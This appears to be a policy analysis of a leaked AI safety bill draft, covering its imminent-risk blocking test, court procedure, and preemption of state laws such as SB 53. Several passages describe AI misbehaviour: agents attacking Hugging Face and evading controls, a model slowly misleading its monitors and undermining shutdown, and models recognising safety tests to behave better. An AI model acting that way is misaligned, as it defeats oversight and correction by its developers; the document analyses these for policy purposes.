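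The meaning of "imminent" matters more. Bot Mutiny and Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, both give the condition without defining the word. American law uses it in more than one way. Federal workplace safety law applies it to a danger that could kill or seriously hurt someone immediately, or before ordinary enforcement could remove the danger. In a 1996 case about hazardous waste, the Supreme Court said the threat must exist now but its effects may come later.

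If the threat only has to exist now, a model that can already help someone make a weapon might qualify on the day of its release. If the harm itself has to be about to happen, Commerce would probably need evidence of a specific plot or an attack in progress. Cimino compared the blocking power to the government's handling of urgent workplace and chemical dangers, but he was talking about speed. His comparison also would not bind a judge, so Congress would need to define the word.

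The casualty figure combines deaths and serious injuries, so ten deaths and 41 serious injuries would exceed it. The damage figure is a separate alternative, so high damage cannot make up for too few casualties, or the reverse. TechSpot joked that killing 49 people and causing $999 million in damage apparently "isn't really a problem".

Both figures describe how bad the harm would be if it happened, and neither sets a minimum probability. A model with a 1% chance of causing 10,000 deaths would meet the threshold for size, while one certain to cause 40 would not. A court interpreting "foreseeable" and "imminent" would have to decide how likely the harm must be.

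Press accounts describe loss of control differently. Politico, as quoted in Bot Mutiny, describes it as "the model evading its developer's controls", while Bloomberg describes the AI "going beyond human control". If an agent slips out of a test environment but staff can still switch it off, it has evaded its developer's controls but has not gone beyond human control. Politico's wording is the better guide because Politico had the document and Bloomberg relied on Politico.

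### How California defines catastrophic risk

California's SB 53 uses the same two figures to define "catastrophic risk". The table compares that definition, taken from AGORA's archived copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), with the draft's test as Politico described it.

| | SB 53's "catastrophic risk" | The draft's blocking test |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the risk | Foreseeable and material | Foreseeable and imminent |
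| People | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | The same |
| Damage | More than $1 billion in damage to property, or loss of it | More than $1 billion in damages |
| Weapons | Expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Biological weapons |
| Cyberattacks | Attacks by a model with no meaningful human oversight | Cyberattacks |
| Other crimes | Murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model with no meaningful human oversight | None |
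| Loss of control | A model evades its developer or its user | A model evades its developer |

A "material" risk is one substantial enough to matter, and it can lie years ahead. Replacing that word with "imminent" is the largest change.

The draft's list is also shorter. It leaves out chemical weapons, so the test would not cover a model about to help someone release nerve gas in a crowded station, even though the danger could be both imminent and large enough. It also leaves out theft, so the test would not cover a model that stole $2 billion by deceiving people, without hacking anything. Anthropic probably omitted chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons deliberately, because it had named only biological weapons in its June framework.

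The draft appears to cover more cyberattacks than California's law, SB 53. SB 53 counts an attack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, which excludes attacks where a criminal directs the model at each step. Politico's summary of the draft includes no such limit.

California also excludes some harms. A developer is not responsible for information that is already public in much the same form, unless the public source is another foundation model. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). If a break-in cost $200 million to repair and reduced the victim's market value by $5 billion, only the $200 million could count. Congress would have to decide whether to adopt these exclusions. The exclusion for public information could matter a great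 deal in court, where a developer might argue that its model had only repeated what textbooks contain.

### The same figures in a different role

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk sets the scope of the safety frameworks and model reports that large developers publish. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and they must not mislead anyone about these risks. A developer that does all this can release a model that poses a catastrophic risk without breaking SB 53. The Assembly committee called the law "very light-touch" and noted that it sets no particular standards for what developers disclose.

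Elsewhere, SB 53 uses imminence to shorten a reporting deadline. Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, even to one person, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

In California, a high threshold lets a developer leave smaller dangers out of its safety plan, while in the draft it would prevent the government from using the new blocking power against them. One can reasonably argue that it should take more danger to justify blocking a model than to justify requiring a report, since a mistaken report wastes some staff time and a mistaken block could keep a company from selling its main product. But that argument supports setting a threshold specifically for blocking, whereas California's legislators chose theirs for disclosure.

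An earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The final law lowered it to more than 50, which suggests that the figures were negotiated. Mowshowitz likewise calls such thresholds a compromise between people worried about AI, who want them lower, and the industry, which wants them higher.

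### Applying the test

Suppose tests show that a new model gives expert-level help with making a dangerous pathogen, but nobody knows of anyone planning an attack. The harm is foreseeable, biological weapons are on the list, and an outbreak could easily kill more than 50 people, so the only doubt is whether the harm is imminent.

Suppose also that 10 million people use the model, and that two of them try to make the pathogen within a year, each with a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is then almost 10%. A judge could find this threat imminent if they thought it only had to exist now, but not if they required a known attacker. By the time the police identified an attacker, that person might already have the instructions, and blocking the model would not take them back. Under SB 53, the same model would very probably pose a catastrophic risk from the start.

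The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 involved two of the listed causes, a cyberattack and a model evading its developer's controls. Such attacks are almost certainly foreseeable now, and the danger was clearly imminent while the agents were still active. It is harder to show that the danger was large enough, because Politico found that none of the incidents reported that summer appeared to have caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny.

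The test covers future harm as well as damage already done, so Commerce could argue that agents able to break into one company might break into a hospital network or a payment system next. It would have to show that such an attack was imminent and that the harm would exceed one of the figures. A single break-in with modest damage would be weak evidence for that.

**A slow loss of control.** A company might hand more and more of its internal work to a model that learns, over a year, to mislead the systems that monitor it. Evading the developer's controls is on the list, and the eventual harm could far exceed the figures. But for most of that year, nobody could show that a disaster was imminent. By the time someone could, the model might already have compromised the means of shutting it down.

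The other conditions could also be disputed. The Institute for Security and Technology, commenting on OpenAI's policy plan, noted that loss of control has no agreed evaluation method, so experts could disagree about whether the harm was foreseeable. If the company had knowingly given the model its authority, the developer could argue that the model had not evaded anything.

Suppose criminals use a model to break into 20,000 small businesses, and each loses $60,000, for a total of $1.2 billion. Cyberattacks are on the list, and the harm is foreseeable and already under way. The case meets the damage figure only if the losses can be added together.

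SB 53 counts only harm from "a single incident", which would probably exclude thousands of separate break-ins. The earlier version that MultiState describes referred to a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", so a gang's coordinated campaign might have qualified. Politico's summary of the draft does not mention a single-incident rule. If the draft copied that rule from California along with the figures, it would cover one attack that did $1.1 billion in damage but not these break-ins.

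### Is the bar too high?

Critics think the bill's thresholds are too high, and the events of 2026 gave them real cases to cite. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, acknowledges that a generous reader could see the bill as an attempt to let the government intervene before a disaster, but he calls it "a bad joke". Mowshowitz argues that the thresholds were always too high, and says critics can now point to Hugging Face instead of relying on imagined scenarios.

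TechCrunch made a slightly different complaint, which Bot Mutiny quotes, that the risks in the draft are "a little bit far afield" from the hacking by AI agents that had lately worried the industry. This is only half right, because the draft's list does cover hacking by agents, but its threshold for harm would exclude most of the known cases.

Cimino answered that the threshold was "pulled directly from existing standards in California law", but added that it was probably time to re-evaluate it. The figures do match California's, but California's definition does not require imminence, and the draft's list of causes is mostly narrower than California's. Not everyone accepts SB 53 as a model for Congress, either. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the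 suspicions of California's attorney general.

Cimino also pointed out that the threshold would not free companies from liability. The 20,000 businesses and Hugging Face could sue, and a large developer could afford to pay them. Liability is a weaker answer to an epidemic, because payment would not undo the deaths and the damages might exceed everything the developer owned.

His last point was that the threshold does not affect the government's other tools. That may be true of the threshold itself, but according to Bot Mutiny, another clause would stop any other federal "department, agency, or officer" from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. Cimino said that export controls and other national security powers would survive. That is compatible with the clause only if using those powers does not count as suspending a model. In practice it can come close, as it did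 in the summer of 2026, when export controls shut down two of Anthropic's most advanced models.

That episode is also the best argument for a demanding test. Politico reported that officials reached the decision in "a whirlwind series of phone calls" with the company's executives, and any developer would want protection against a repeat. However, that protection comes mainly from making officials produce evidence and convince a judge, because an official acting in bad faith could allege a $1 billion risk as easily as a $100 million one.

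Even if Congress cut the figures to five people and $100 million, whether the government could block a model in the pathogen case or the slow loss of control would still depend on what "imminent" means. In Anthropic's June framework, imminence mattered only for emergency measures, but the draft made it a condition of any blocking order.

Blocking a model may not be the most useful response to incidents like the Hugging Face one. In August, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI called for mandatory incident reporting, the ability to investigate serious incidents, and more visibility into how companies use their models internally. These measures would let officials find out why a model had escaped and whether the developer had fixed the fault, without first showing that the next escape would kill more than 50 people.

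## How would the government get a model stopped?

If officials believed that a model posed an imminent enumerated risk, they would have to persuade a judge to order its developer to withdraw it. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could bring the case, and Stanciuc reports that it would have to make its own argument. According to Hashim, that means explaining in detail why the model is dangerous, separately from anything the independent evaluator has said. Commerce could not just forward the evaluator's 72-hour report to the court.

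Anthony Cimino of Anthropic described the aim a little differently. In the statement that Mowshowitz quotes, he said Commerce should be able to ask a court to block a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards", and that an evaluator's assessment would back the request. The two accounts are compatible if Commerce may use the assessment as evidence but not rely on it alone. They leave open whether Commerce could go to court without a worrying assessment, for example after a tip from an employee. If it could not, a lenient evaluator could in effect prevent Commerce from seeking a court order.

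### What the judge would decide

A single federal court in Washington would hear these cases, Rijo reports. It would most likely be the US District Court for the District of Columbia, which often handles disputes with federal agencies. Using one court would prevent both sides from seeking a friendlier judge elsewhere, and its judges would gradually gain experience with AI.

The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, in the words Hashim quotes, meaning it would reach its own conclusions rather than give weight to theirs. The phrase changes little on questions of law, because the Supreme Court told federal judges in 2024 to stop deferring to agencies' readings of statutes. It changes more on technical questions, because the Supreme Court said in a 1983 case about nuclear waste that judges should be at their most deferential when an agency makes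 scientific predictions within its expertise.

That 1983 rule applies when someone challenges a decision an agency has already made. Under the draft, Commerce would be an ordinary party asking for an order, and judges in ordinary lawsuits find the facts for themselves. So the phrase is less radical than it sounds, though it would discourage a judge from trusting the department's experts on a close call. It would also mean the judge did not have to accept a lenient evaluator's clean report on the model.

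The judge would also have to consider the harm an order would cause "to the frontier developer, to users, and to the public". An order would last for an initial 45 days, so Commerce could presumably ask for more time.

Hashim's account of the procedure mentions no standard of proof, emergency route, rules for renewal or right of appeal. Where a statute says nothing on these points, the general practice of the federal courts fills most of the gaps:

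- In most civil cases, the side asking for an order must show that its claims are more likely true than not. Commerce would have to show that the risk probably existed and met the draft's test. It would not have to show that a disaster was more likely than not.
- A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, even before hearing the other side, if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. Such an order normally lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for good cause.
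- To renew a blocking order, Commerce would probably have to show that the danger remained.
- Either side can appeal at once when a judge grants or refuses an injunction. From Washington, the appeal would go to the D.C. Circuit.

A detailed procedure in the final statute could displace any of these.

### An example, from assessment to order

Suppose the draft has become law. In early 2028 an evaluator finds that a model already on sale can take over the control systems of water-treatment plants, and the police know of a gang trying to use it for that. The table follows the case through the courts. The date is a guess where a step has no known deadline.

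| Date in 2028 | Step | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | The evaluator completes its assessment | One assessment every 180 days |
| 9 March | The evaluator reports the danger to Commerce | 72 hours |
| 30 March | Commerce finishes its own case and petitions the court | No known deadline |
| 6 April | The developer responds and the court holds a hearing | No known deadline |
| 13 April | The judge orders the developer to suspend the model | No known deadline |
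| 28 May | The order expires unless the court extends it | 45 days |

The model stays on sale for 38 days after the assessment ends, and the 72-hour deadline accounts for only three of them. The guesses are fairly optimistic, because Commerce's staff would want to reproduce the evaluator's tests, which they could not do without access to the model, and the developer would want time to hire its own experts. An extra month at either stage would give the gang until mid-May.

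A temporary restraining order would shorten this timetable. Commerce could go to court on 10 March with the evaluator's report and a statement from the police. The judge could suspend the model that day and hear the full argument within two weeks. Cimino said Anthropic wants a court "to act quickly in an emergency", so the company should have no objection in principle. But a developer could argue that the draft rules out such an order by requiring a separate, detailed case, a question Congress could settle by adding a sentence to the bill.

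### The harm of leaving a model available

The draft left Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, "viscerally angry". One of his objections, as Hashim relays it, is that the draft lists the damage an order would do among the harms the judge would have to consider, but does not mention the damage the public might suffer without one.

Suppose the model in the example earns its developer $20 million a day. A 45-day order would cost the company $900 million in revenue, not counting losses to customers who depend on the model. Suppose also that leaving it on sale carries a 2% chance of a disaster that does $100 billion in damage. The expected loss is $2 billion, more than twice the lost revenue, so a judge who weighed both sides would suspend the model. A judge who kept strictly to the draft's list would count the $900 million loss but not the expected damage from leaving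 the model on sale.

Few judges would read the text that literally, because Commerce would already have shown an imminent risk by the time the judge turned to the costs. Judges also normally weigh the hardship to each side and the public interest when deciding on injunctions, and nothing in the words Hashim quotes forbids that. But the developer's lawyers would argue that Congress chose its list deliberately, and courts often accept such arguments. The omission would therefore matter most in close cases.

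It would also favour the most popular models, because the more people use a model, the more an order harms its developer and users. The draft does not account for the added opportunities that wide use gives a dangerous model to cause a disaster.

Chemical safety law, which Cimino offered as a comparison, handles costs differently. The Toxic Substances Control Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency ask a federal court for urgent relief against an imminently hazardous chemical. Since 2016 the Act has required the risk to be judged "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors", so a manufacturer's potential losses don't affect whether its chemical counts as hazardous. A judge may still consider costs when deciding what to order.

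### Suspend first, argue later?

Mowshowitz thinks the draft puts the steps in the wrong order, and that the government must be able to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterwards. His reason is that some mistakes with frontier AI, including a loss of human control, may be impossible to undo. He thinks weighing harms against benefits makes sense for ordinary dangers, such as workplace and chemical hazards.

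This argument is stronger when the potential harm is greater. At $20 million a day, a five-day suspension costs the developer $100 million. If a cyberattack would do $1 billion in damage, the suspension is worth that cost only if it has at least a 10% chance of preventing the attack. For a $100 billion disaster, a 0.1% chance is enough. If nobody could recover from the outcome, almost any credible suspicion would justify a short pause.

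The drawback is that, at 0.1%, about 999 of every thousand suspensions would prevent nothing. Officials with that much latitude could easily hide a politically motivated suspension among the cautious ones, and the threat of suspension might be enough to extract concessions from a company. Mowshowitz says he takes the potential for such abuse seriously, "especially abuse of threats".

Workplace safety law already allows something close to the take-it-down-first plan Mowshowitz wants, though he calls it that plan "with a fig leaf". Section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act lets the Secretary of Labor ask a federal district court to stop conditions that pose an imminent danger. The judge can issue a temporary order without notifying the employer, but that order lasts no more than five days.

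Anthropic's analogy is accurate about the basic arrangement, in which an official asks and a judge decides, but much less accurate about how demanding the procedure is. Under section 13, a danger to a single worker is enough, which is far below the draft's threshold. Section 13 does not require the judge to consider the employer's lost revenue, though it does let staff stay on site to remove the danger, shut a plant down safely or keep a continuous process ready to restart. If the Secretary arbitrarily refuses to go to court, workers at risk can sue to make the Secretary act. Neither Hashim nor Cimino mentions an equivalent in the draft.

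The evidence is also usually simpler in a workplace. An inspector can photograph a deep trench with no supports, and a judge can understand the danger in minutes. Commerce would have to explain disputed test results about software that behaves differently from one attempt to the next. A quick final decision would be harder to reach, which is a good reason to have a short emergency stage first.

Some safety laws let officials act before going to a judge. A federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can order everyone out of the affected area, and the mine's operator can contest the order afterwards. If Congress accepted Mowshowitz's view of the stakes, mining law would be a closer precedent than section 13.

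### What happened in June 2026

The government has already taken two of Anthropic's AI models out of use without going to a judge. In June 2026 a Commerce Department directive imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then the company's newest models. The Cato Institute noted that the administration gave no public explanation. American Action Forum attributes the decision to the White House and describes it as an ad hoc use of existing export-control law amid growing concern about cybersecurity.

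The directive required Anthropic to suspend access for foreign users. An online service can't easily establish each customer's nationality, so Anthropic suspended access for everyone rather than risk breaking the order. Americans lost access too, even though the order formally concerned exports.

Officials did not have to prove anything to a court beforehand. Anthropic would also have had difficulty challenging them afterwards, because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies usually use to sue federal agencies. The company would have had to rely on narrower grounds, such as a violation of its constitutional rights.

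Mowshowitz supports suspending first but calls the way the government did it terrible. He says it permanently damaged relations with American allies and the reliability of American technology, and he would prefer a formal mechanism that a developer could quickly challenge in court. He and Anthropic therefore agree that a judge should be involved, but disagree about whether the model should stay available while the judge decides.

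Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon provides a better argument for involving the judge at the start. The Defense Department had designated the company a supply chain risk to national security. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that in August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the designation was not based on a credible threat. The judge found that the designation was retaliation for the company's public criticism of the administration's position in contract negotiations.

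Techdirt reports that the government had also ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company. The court permanently blocked these actions, finding that they violated the First Amendment and Anthropic's right to due process and were arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act. Anthropic had won a preliminary injunction by late March, but the final ruling took another five months, and a developer with its main model offline might not be able to wait that long.

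A divided panel of the D.C. Circuit was more receptive to the Pentagon and allowed it to exclude Claude from its supply chain, and Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The company argued that the decision exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Under the draft, the D.C. Circuit would probably also hear appeals from blocking orders, so the choice of a Washington court does not obviously favour Anthropic.

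The Pentagon case shows that officials can use a national security label to punish a company, and that a judge who demands evidence can stop them. That is an argument for a court hearing, but not for a list of harms that covers only one side.

### Leaving the decision to one department

The draft would bar any other federal agency or official from suspending a model. This would spare developers conflicting orders and prevent a hostile official in another department from shutting down their products. The Pentagon dispute probably helps explain why Anthropic wanted this rule.

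It is less clear whether the rule would have prevented the June directive. Commerce administers most export controls, so a rule that bars other departments from suspending models may not affect those controls. The directive also restricted foreigners' access to the models rather than formally suspending them.

If a court accepted Cimino's assurance that export controls would remain available, officials could repeat the June directive as soon as the bill became law. They would have good reason to prefer it to the new procedure, since export controls require no hearing and no proof that 50 people are in danger. But a court might instead decide that forcing a model offline through export controls counts as suspending it, which only a judge could order. That ruling would protect developers, but the government would lose a power that Cimino said it would keep.

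Congress could avoid this conflict by limiting what the controls can be used for. Commerce could still use them to keep a model away from particular countries or people, but would have to go to court before doing anything that forced the model off the American market.

Ordinary regulators might also lose powers. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made the photo app developer Everalbum delete facial recognition models it had built with users' photos. The Commission would keep this kind of remedy against the largest AI developers if the exclusivity rule covers only suspensions for catastrophic risk, but would lose it if the rule covers every reason for suspending a frontier model.

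Commerce's exclusive authority also means that nobody else in the federal government could act if it did not. The department's leaders might be overworked, afraid of losing in court, or friendly with the developer. An Energy Department scientist who realised that a model was helping someone build a biological weapon could alert Commerce, but the scientist's own department could not ask the court for an order. The draft would also limit state legislatures and courts, so responsibility would rest almost entirely with Commerce. Congress could reduce the risk by letting the Attorney General petition the same court when Commerce fails to act, and the developer would still get its hearing.

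### Does a court make regulators stricter?

In December, Dario Amodei gave a different defence of court control in a post on X, which the Chinese news site ifeng published in translation as 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). He argued that an agency with arbitrary power over releases does not have to follow a disciplined process and may end up approving models more leniently. In his view, agencies that have to justify their decisions, for instance to a court, tend in practice to be stricter and more rigorous, so a law that sounds lenient can turn out strict, and vice versa. He believes Anthropic's experience of training and releasing models helps it foresee such effects.

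Aviation offers some evidence that an agency able to act without a judge may still be slow to do so. The Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft on its own authority, but it took three days to ground the Boeing 737 MAX after the second crash in March 2019. By then, China and the European Union had already acted.

The history of chemical regulation is evidence against this. In 1989, after about ten years of work, the Environmental Protection Agency banned most products containing asbestos. A federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in 1991, partly because the agency had not shown that it had chosen the least burdensome way to deal with the risk. The agency did not ban another existing chemical under the same part of the law until after Congress rewrote it in 2016.

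Amodei may well be right that officials prepare more carefully when they expect a judge to question them. But the asbestos case suggests they may also bring fewer cases, especially if the law makes them account for the costs to industry. Cimino acknowledged this danger when he said the standard must not be so demanding that officials fail to use the power when a case calls for it.

Amodei also compares only a court process and arbitrary power, but Congress has other choices. It could let Commerce suspend a model for five days and require the department to justify the suspension to a judge before it ended. Officials would face the same questions from the same court, and if they had no good answers, the developer would have lost five days of business.

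### Whom does the procedure protect?

Critics attribute these choices to Anthropic's own circumstances. Hashim sees the draft as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself after its clashes with what he calls "a capricious executive branch". He quotes Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic worries more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government can enforce them against everyone. In his reply to Cimino, Mowshowitz added that the company seemed to be putting its business interests first.

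Cimino answered that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse. Amodei asked safety advocates not to automatically dismiss Anthropic's views as corporate interest, though he conceded that the company has biases. He also said that some parts of the government had been hostile to the company, partly because it pushed for regulation. If so, a power that officials can easily abuse would threaten the companies most willing to support strict laws.

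Anthropic's conduct before the leak supports both sides. The Next Web noted that the company was fighting the Pentagon in court when it published its June framework, which proposed a government power to block models. A company concerned only with protecting itself would be unlikely to have proposed that then. The following month, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing an AI bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to Punchbowl News, as cited in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to...*. Anthropic objected to giving Commerce an ongoing injunction power, but it also pushed for mandatory public disclosure of risks, which would have applied to Anthropic itself.

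A rule that prevents abuse of this power can serve Anthropic and still be a good rule, because the public has an interest in preventing abuse too. When Fable 5 went offline, millions of people who had not misused it lost access. A government that can close an AI service without giving reasons can also use that power against speech it dislikes.

The need for a judge and for evidence would stop an official who acted in bad faith, and the refusal of deference would make it harder for such an official to bluff. The exclusivity rule would keep most departments from trying. The instruction to consider the developer's losses adds almost no protection against bad faith, because a case with no evidence fails however small those losses are. It would matter only when Commerce had real evidence of danger, and then it would help the developer. This makes it the draft's best support for the critics' reading.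 Amodei's December post does not explain the instruction, and he wrote there that he had never read the draft himself.

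## Which state laws would it override, and could its own rules be updated?

The draft would override state rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation of AI developers. It would also stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, even if Commerce had declined to take a dangerous model to court or had tried and lost.

State laws on other subjects would stay in force. Stanciuc mentions child safety and civil rights, and Rijo adds privacy, consumer protection and rules on how companies use AI. For example, a state could still regulate a bank that uses a model to decide who gets a loan. Mowshowitz quotes Anthony Cimino of Anthropic as saying that the draft also allows state whistleblower laws and keeps common-law liability, the judge-made rules under which injured people can sue.

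Cimino said that where the bill's language is ambiguous, it favours the states. This matters for laws that the bill might or might not override. California, for instance, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. This is a public disclosure about a model, but it has more to do with copyright and personal information than with catastrophes, so the law would probably survive.

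### What would happen to the three state laws

Hashim names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws Anthropic's draft would preempt. The June discussion draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan could have displaced the same three laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

The draft would override nearly all of California's SB 53, including its requirements for safety frameworks, model reports, incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from internal models. California could keep the law's plan for a public computing cluster and its whistleblower protections, but those protections would cover less. Anthropic described them in 2025 as protecting employees who report violations of SB 53's requirements or a specific and substantial danger to the public. Without those requirements, an engineer who learned that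 their company had ignored its safety framework would have to show such a danger or rely on the draft's federal whistleblower protections.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. It resembles California's SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days. It also sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the largest developers. The office could remain under the draft, but it would have few rules left to enforce.

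Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in May 2026, as Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reported. Anthropic's draft would override the Illinois bill's requirements for published safety plans and incident reports, as well as any requirement for outside audits in Illinois or any other state. It would leave whistleblower protections in place.

The draft would replace most of what the three laws require with similar federal duties that would be stricter in some ways. They would apply to models trained with a tenth of the computing power that SB 53 specifies and include regular outside evaluations, which Anthropic presented in June as a step beyond California and New York law.

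The public would lose some enforcement, however. Today a developer that hides an incident may face enforcement by officials in more than one state. Under the draft, those officials could no longer enforce their states' disclosure rules. They might still sue a company for lying about safety, because the draft keeps consumer protection laws, which generally forbid deceptive claims, but those laws would not help them against a company that said nothing.

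CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while modest ones that matched the industry's existing practice had become law. If so, the public would lose fairly little if the draft overrode the laws already on the books. It would lose more if the draft blocked laws that states have yet to pass. Hashim wrote in October that stronger laws were imminent. Massachusetts legislators, for example, are negotiating a requirement for independent evaluations. If Congress passed the draft, the state could not enforce that requirement even if they agreed on a text.

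### The bar on state suspensions

Hashim reports that the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. A legislature could not revive the relevant parts of SB 1047, the California bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and would have let the state's attorney general ask a court to intervene. A judge hearing an ordinary lawsuit could not order a suspension for that reason either.

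Because of the words "on catastrophic-risk grounds," whether the bill overrides a state law would depend on the state's reason for it, as it already does in nuclear law. Federal law reserves radiation safety for the national regulator, but in 1983 the Supreme Court let California keep a moratorium on new nuclear plants because the state's stated concern was that nuclear waste might make them too expensive. California could not have refused a plant because the reactor might melt down.

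A similar rule for AI would let a state judge suspend a chatbot that illegally collected children's data, but not one that might help someone make a biological weapon. Many real cases would involve both kinds of risk. For example, a model might help criminals defraud pensioners and also show signs of evading its developer's controls. The attorney general would base the case on fraud, the developer would reply that the state was really worried about loss of control, and the court might spend weeks examining the state's motives while the model stayed on sale.

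The clause also conflicts with what Anthropic was telling California at the time. On 15 October, the day before Politico's report, the company wrote to Newsom that officials should be able to seek court orders blocking models that pose a "serious risk" to the public, according to *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* (Rozen, 2026). *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky* (Stanciuc, 2026) interprets this to mean that California itself should be able to go to court. According to Rijo's site, PPC Land, Newsom had set a November deadline for a study of a "kill switch" for frontier AI, so the letter addressed a question the state was already considering.

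Anthropic's support for giving California this power could be consistent with its June framework, which said states should keep full authority until Congress passes a strong law. But if enacted, the draft would replace a state power to act on "serious" risks with a federal power limited to imminent ones. That federal power would be weaker than the one Anthropic had just recommended to Newsom. Cimino said a few days later that the company wanted to make clearer that states could regulate a developer's capacity to shut down a model.

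### Would a court order become harder to get?

Nathan Calvin of Encode argues that the draft "likely makes it harder than under existing law" to get a court order restricting a frontier model. Whether he is right depends on what courts can do now.

No federal statute was written for halting an AI model, and SB 53 provides for fines but gives nobody the power to halt one. But a state attorney general can already ask a judge to stop a public nuisance, which is conduct that unreasonably endangers the community. California's courts matter most because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have their headquarters in the state, and a court there could in principle order them to withdraw a model everywhere.

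The table compares who can now ask a court to suspend a model with who could under the draft. It assumes the draft defines catastrophic risk roughly as California does, which Anthropic recommended in its framework.

| Danger | Today | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack that is about to cause $5 billion in damage | A state attorney general | Commerce |
| Help with a pathogen, but no known attacker | A state attorney general | Possibly nobody |
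| Help with a nerve gas attack planned for next week | A state attorney general | Probably nobody |
| A fault that could injure ten people | A state attorney general | Probably still a state attorney general |

The pathogen and nerve gas cases support Calvin's view. Both count as catastrophic risks under California's definition, so the draft would bar a state court from acting. But Commerce's narrower test leaves out nerve gas, and it would cover the pathogen only if a judge read "imminent" broadly. In the last case, the danger is too small to count as catastrophic, so the state could probably still act. The odd result would be that a state judge could stop a model that threatened ten people but not one that threatened ten thousand.

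Calvin's claim is weaker for the cyberattack. A state attorney general has no right to inspect the model and no evaluator's report to rely on. The developer would argue that criminals were causing the danger, and might add that the order violated its freedom of speech. The state's power over frontier models is largely untested, and a judge might well refuse to grant the order. The Commerce Department would have a statute written for the situation and possibly an evaluator's findings. An order would probably be easier to get than it is now if the department wanted to act, but no state could take its place if it didn't.

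Keeping liability under state law fills only part of this gap. When someone sues over a dangerous product, courts can normally award money for harm already done and order the defendant to stop. The draft appears to keep the awards but remove the orders where the harm would be catastrophic. Victims could sue after the nerve gas attack, but their state could not have tried to prevent it by having the model suspended. Congress could close most of the gap by making the two tests match, so that states would lose the power to act only where Commerce gained it.

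### Who could strengthen the rules later?

Hashim's remaining objection is that the draft is "remarkably rigid". Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. With state rules gone too, only Congress could make the requirements stricter.

Congress usually leaves this kind of detail to an agency, which keeps it up to date by rulemaking. The agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, and issues a final rule that has the force of law and can be reviewed by courts. In 1998, almost a decade before the iPhone, Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which overrode inconsistent state rules. In 2013 the Federal Trade Commission extended its rule under the Act, without a new vote in Congress, to cover children's photos, their location and the identifiers that companies use to track them across websites.

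Commerce could not do the same for AI evaluations. Suppose researchers show in 2028 that new models can recognise a widely used safety test and behave better while taking it. Commerce could advise evaluators to drop the test but not require them to, and neither could California, because the draft would override state rules on evaluation. If Congress took four years to amend the law, a developer could meanwhile go through eight rounds of evaluation with a test known to be unreliable.

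Four years would be quick by the standards of some safety laws. Congress took 25 years to rewrite the law on toxic chemicals after the asbestos ban failed in court.

Hashim quotes Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes independent auditing of AI companies, who argues that if Congress is going to preempt many state safety laws, it should at least "create a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time". At present, a state legislature that notices a new danger can pass a law about it, as three have already done. A federal law that takes away that ability should provide another way to adapt. AVERI naturally wants the government to set standards for auditors, but that doesn't affect the merits of Purser's argument.

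When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, before it wrote the draft, it said that regulators "should have the ability to update rules as needed". In its June framework, Anthropic proposed that an agency review at least once a year which developers the law covers. It also said that governments should publish standards for evaluators, and that the list of dangers might need to change as understanding improved. It was more guarded about rulemaking, saying that rules could "potentially play a broader role" in keeping guidance current, provided that Congress added procedural and judicial safeguards against too much discretion.

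The last main criticism Cimino discussed was about updating the bill's rules. According to Hashim, Cimino suggested that future policy proposals would address some of the draft's other problems. A later proposal would do little good if Congress had already passed this draft, because changing it would take another act of Congress.

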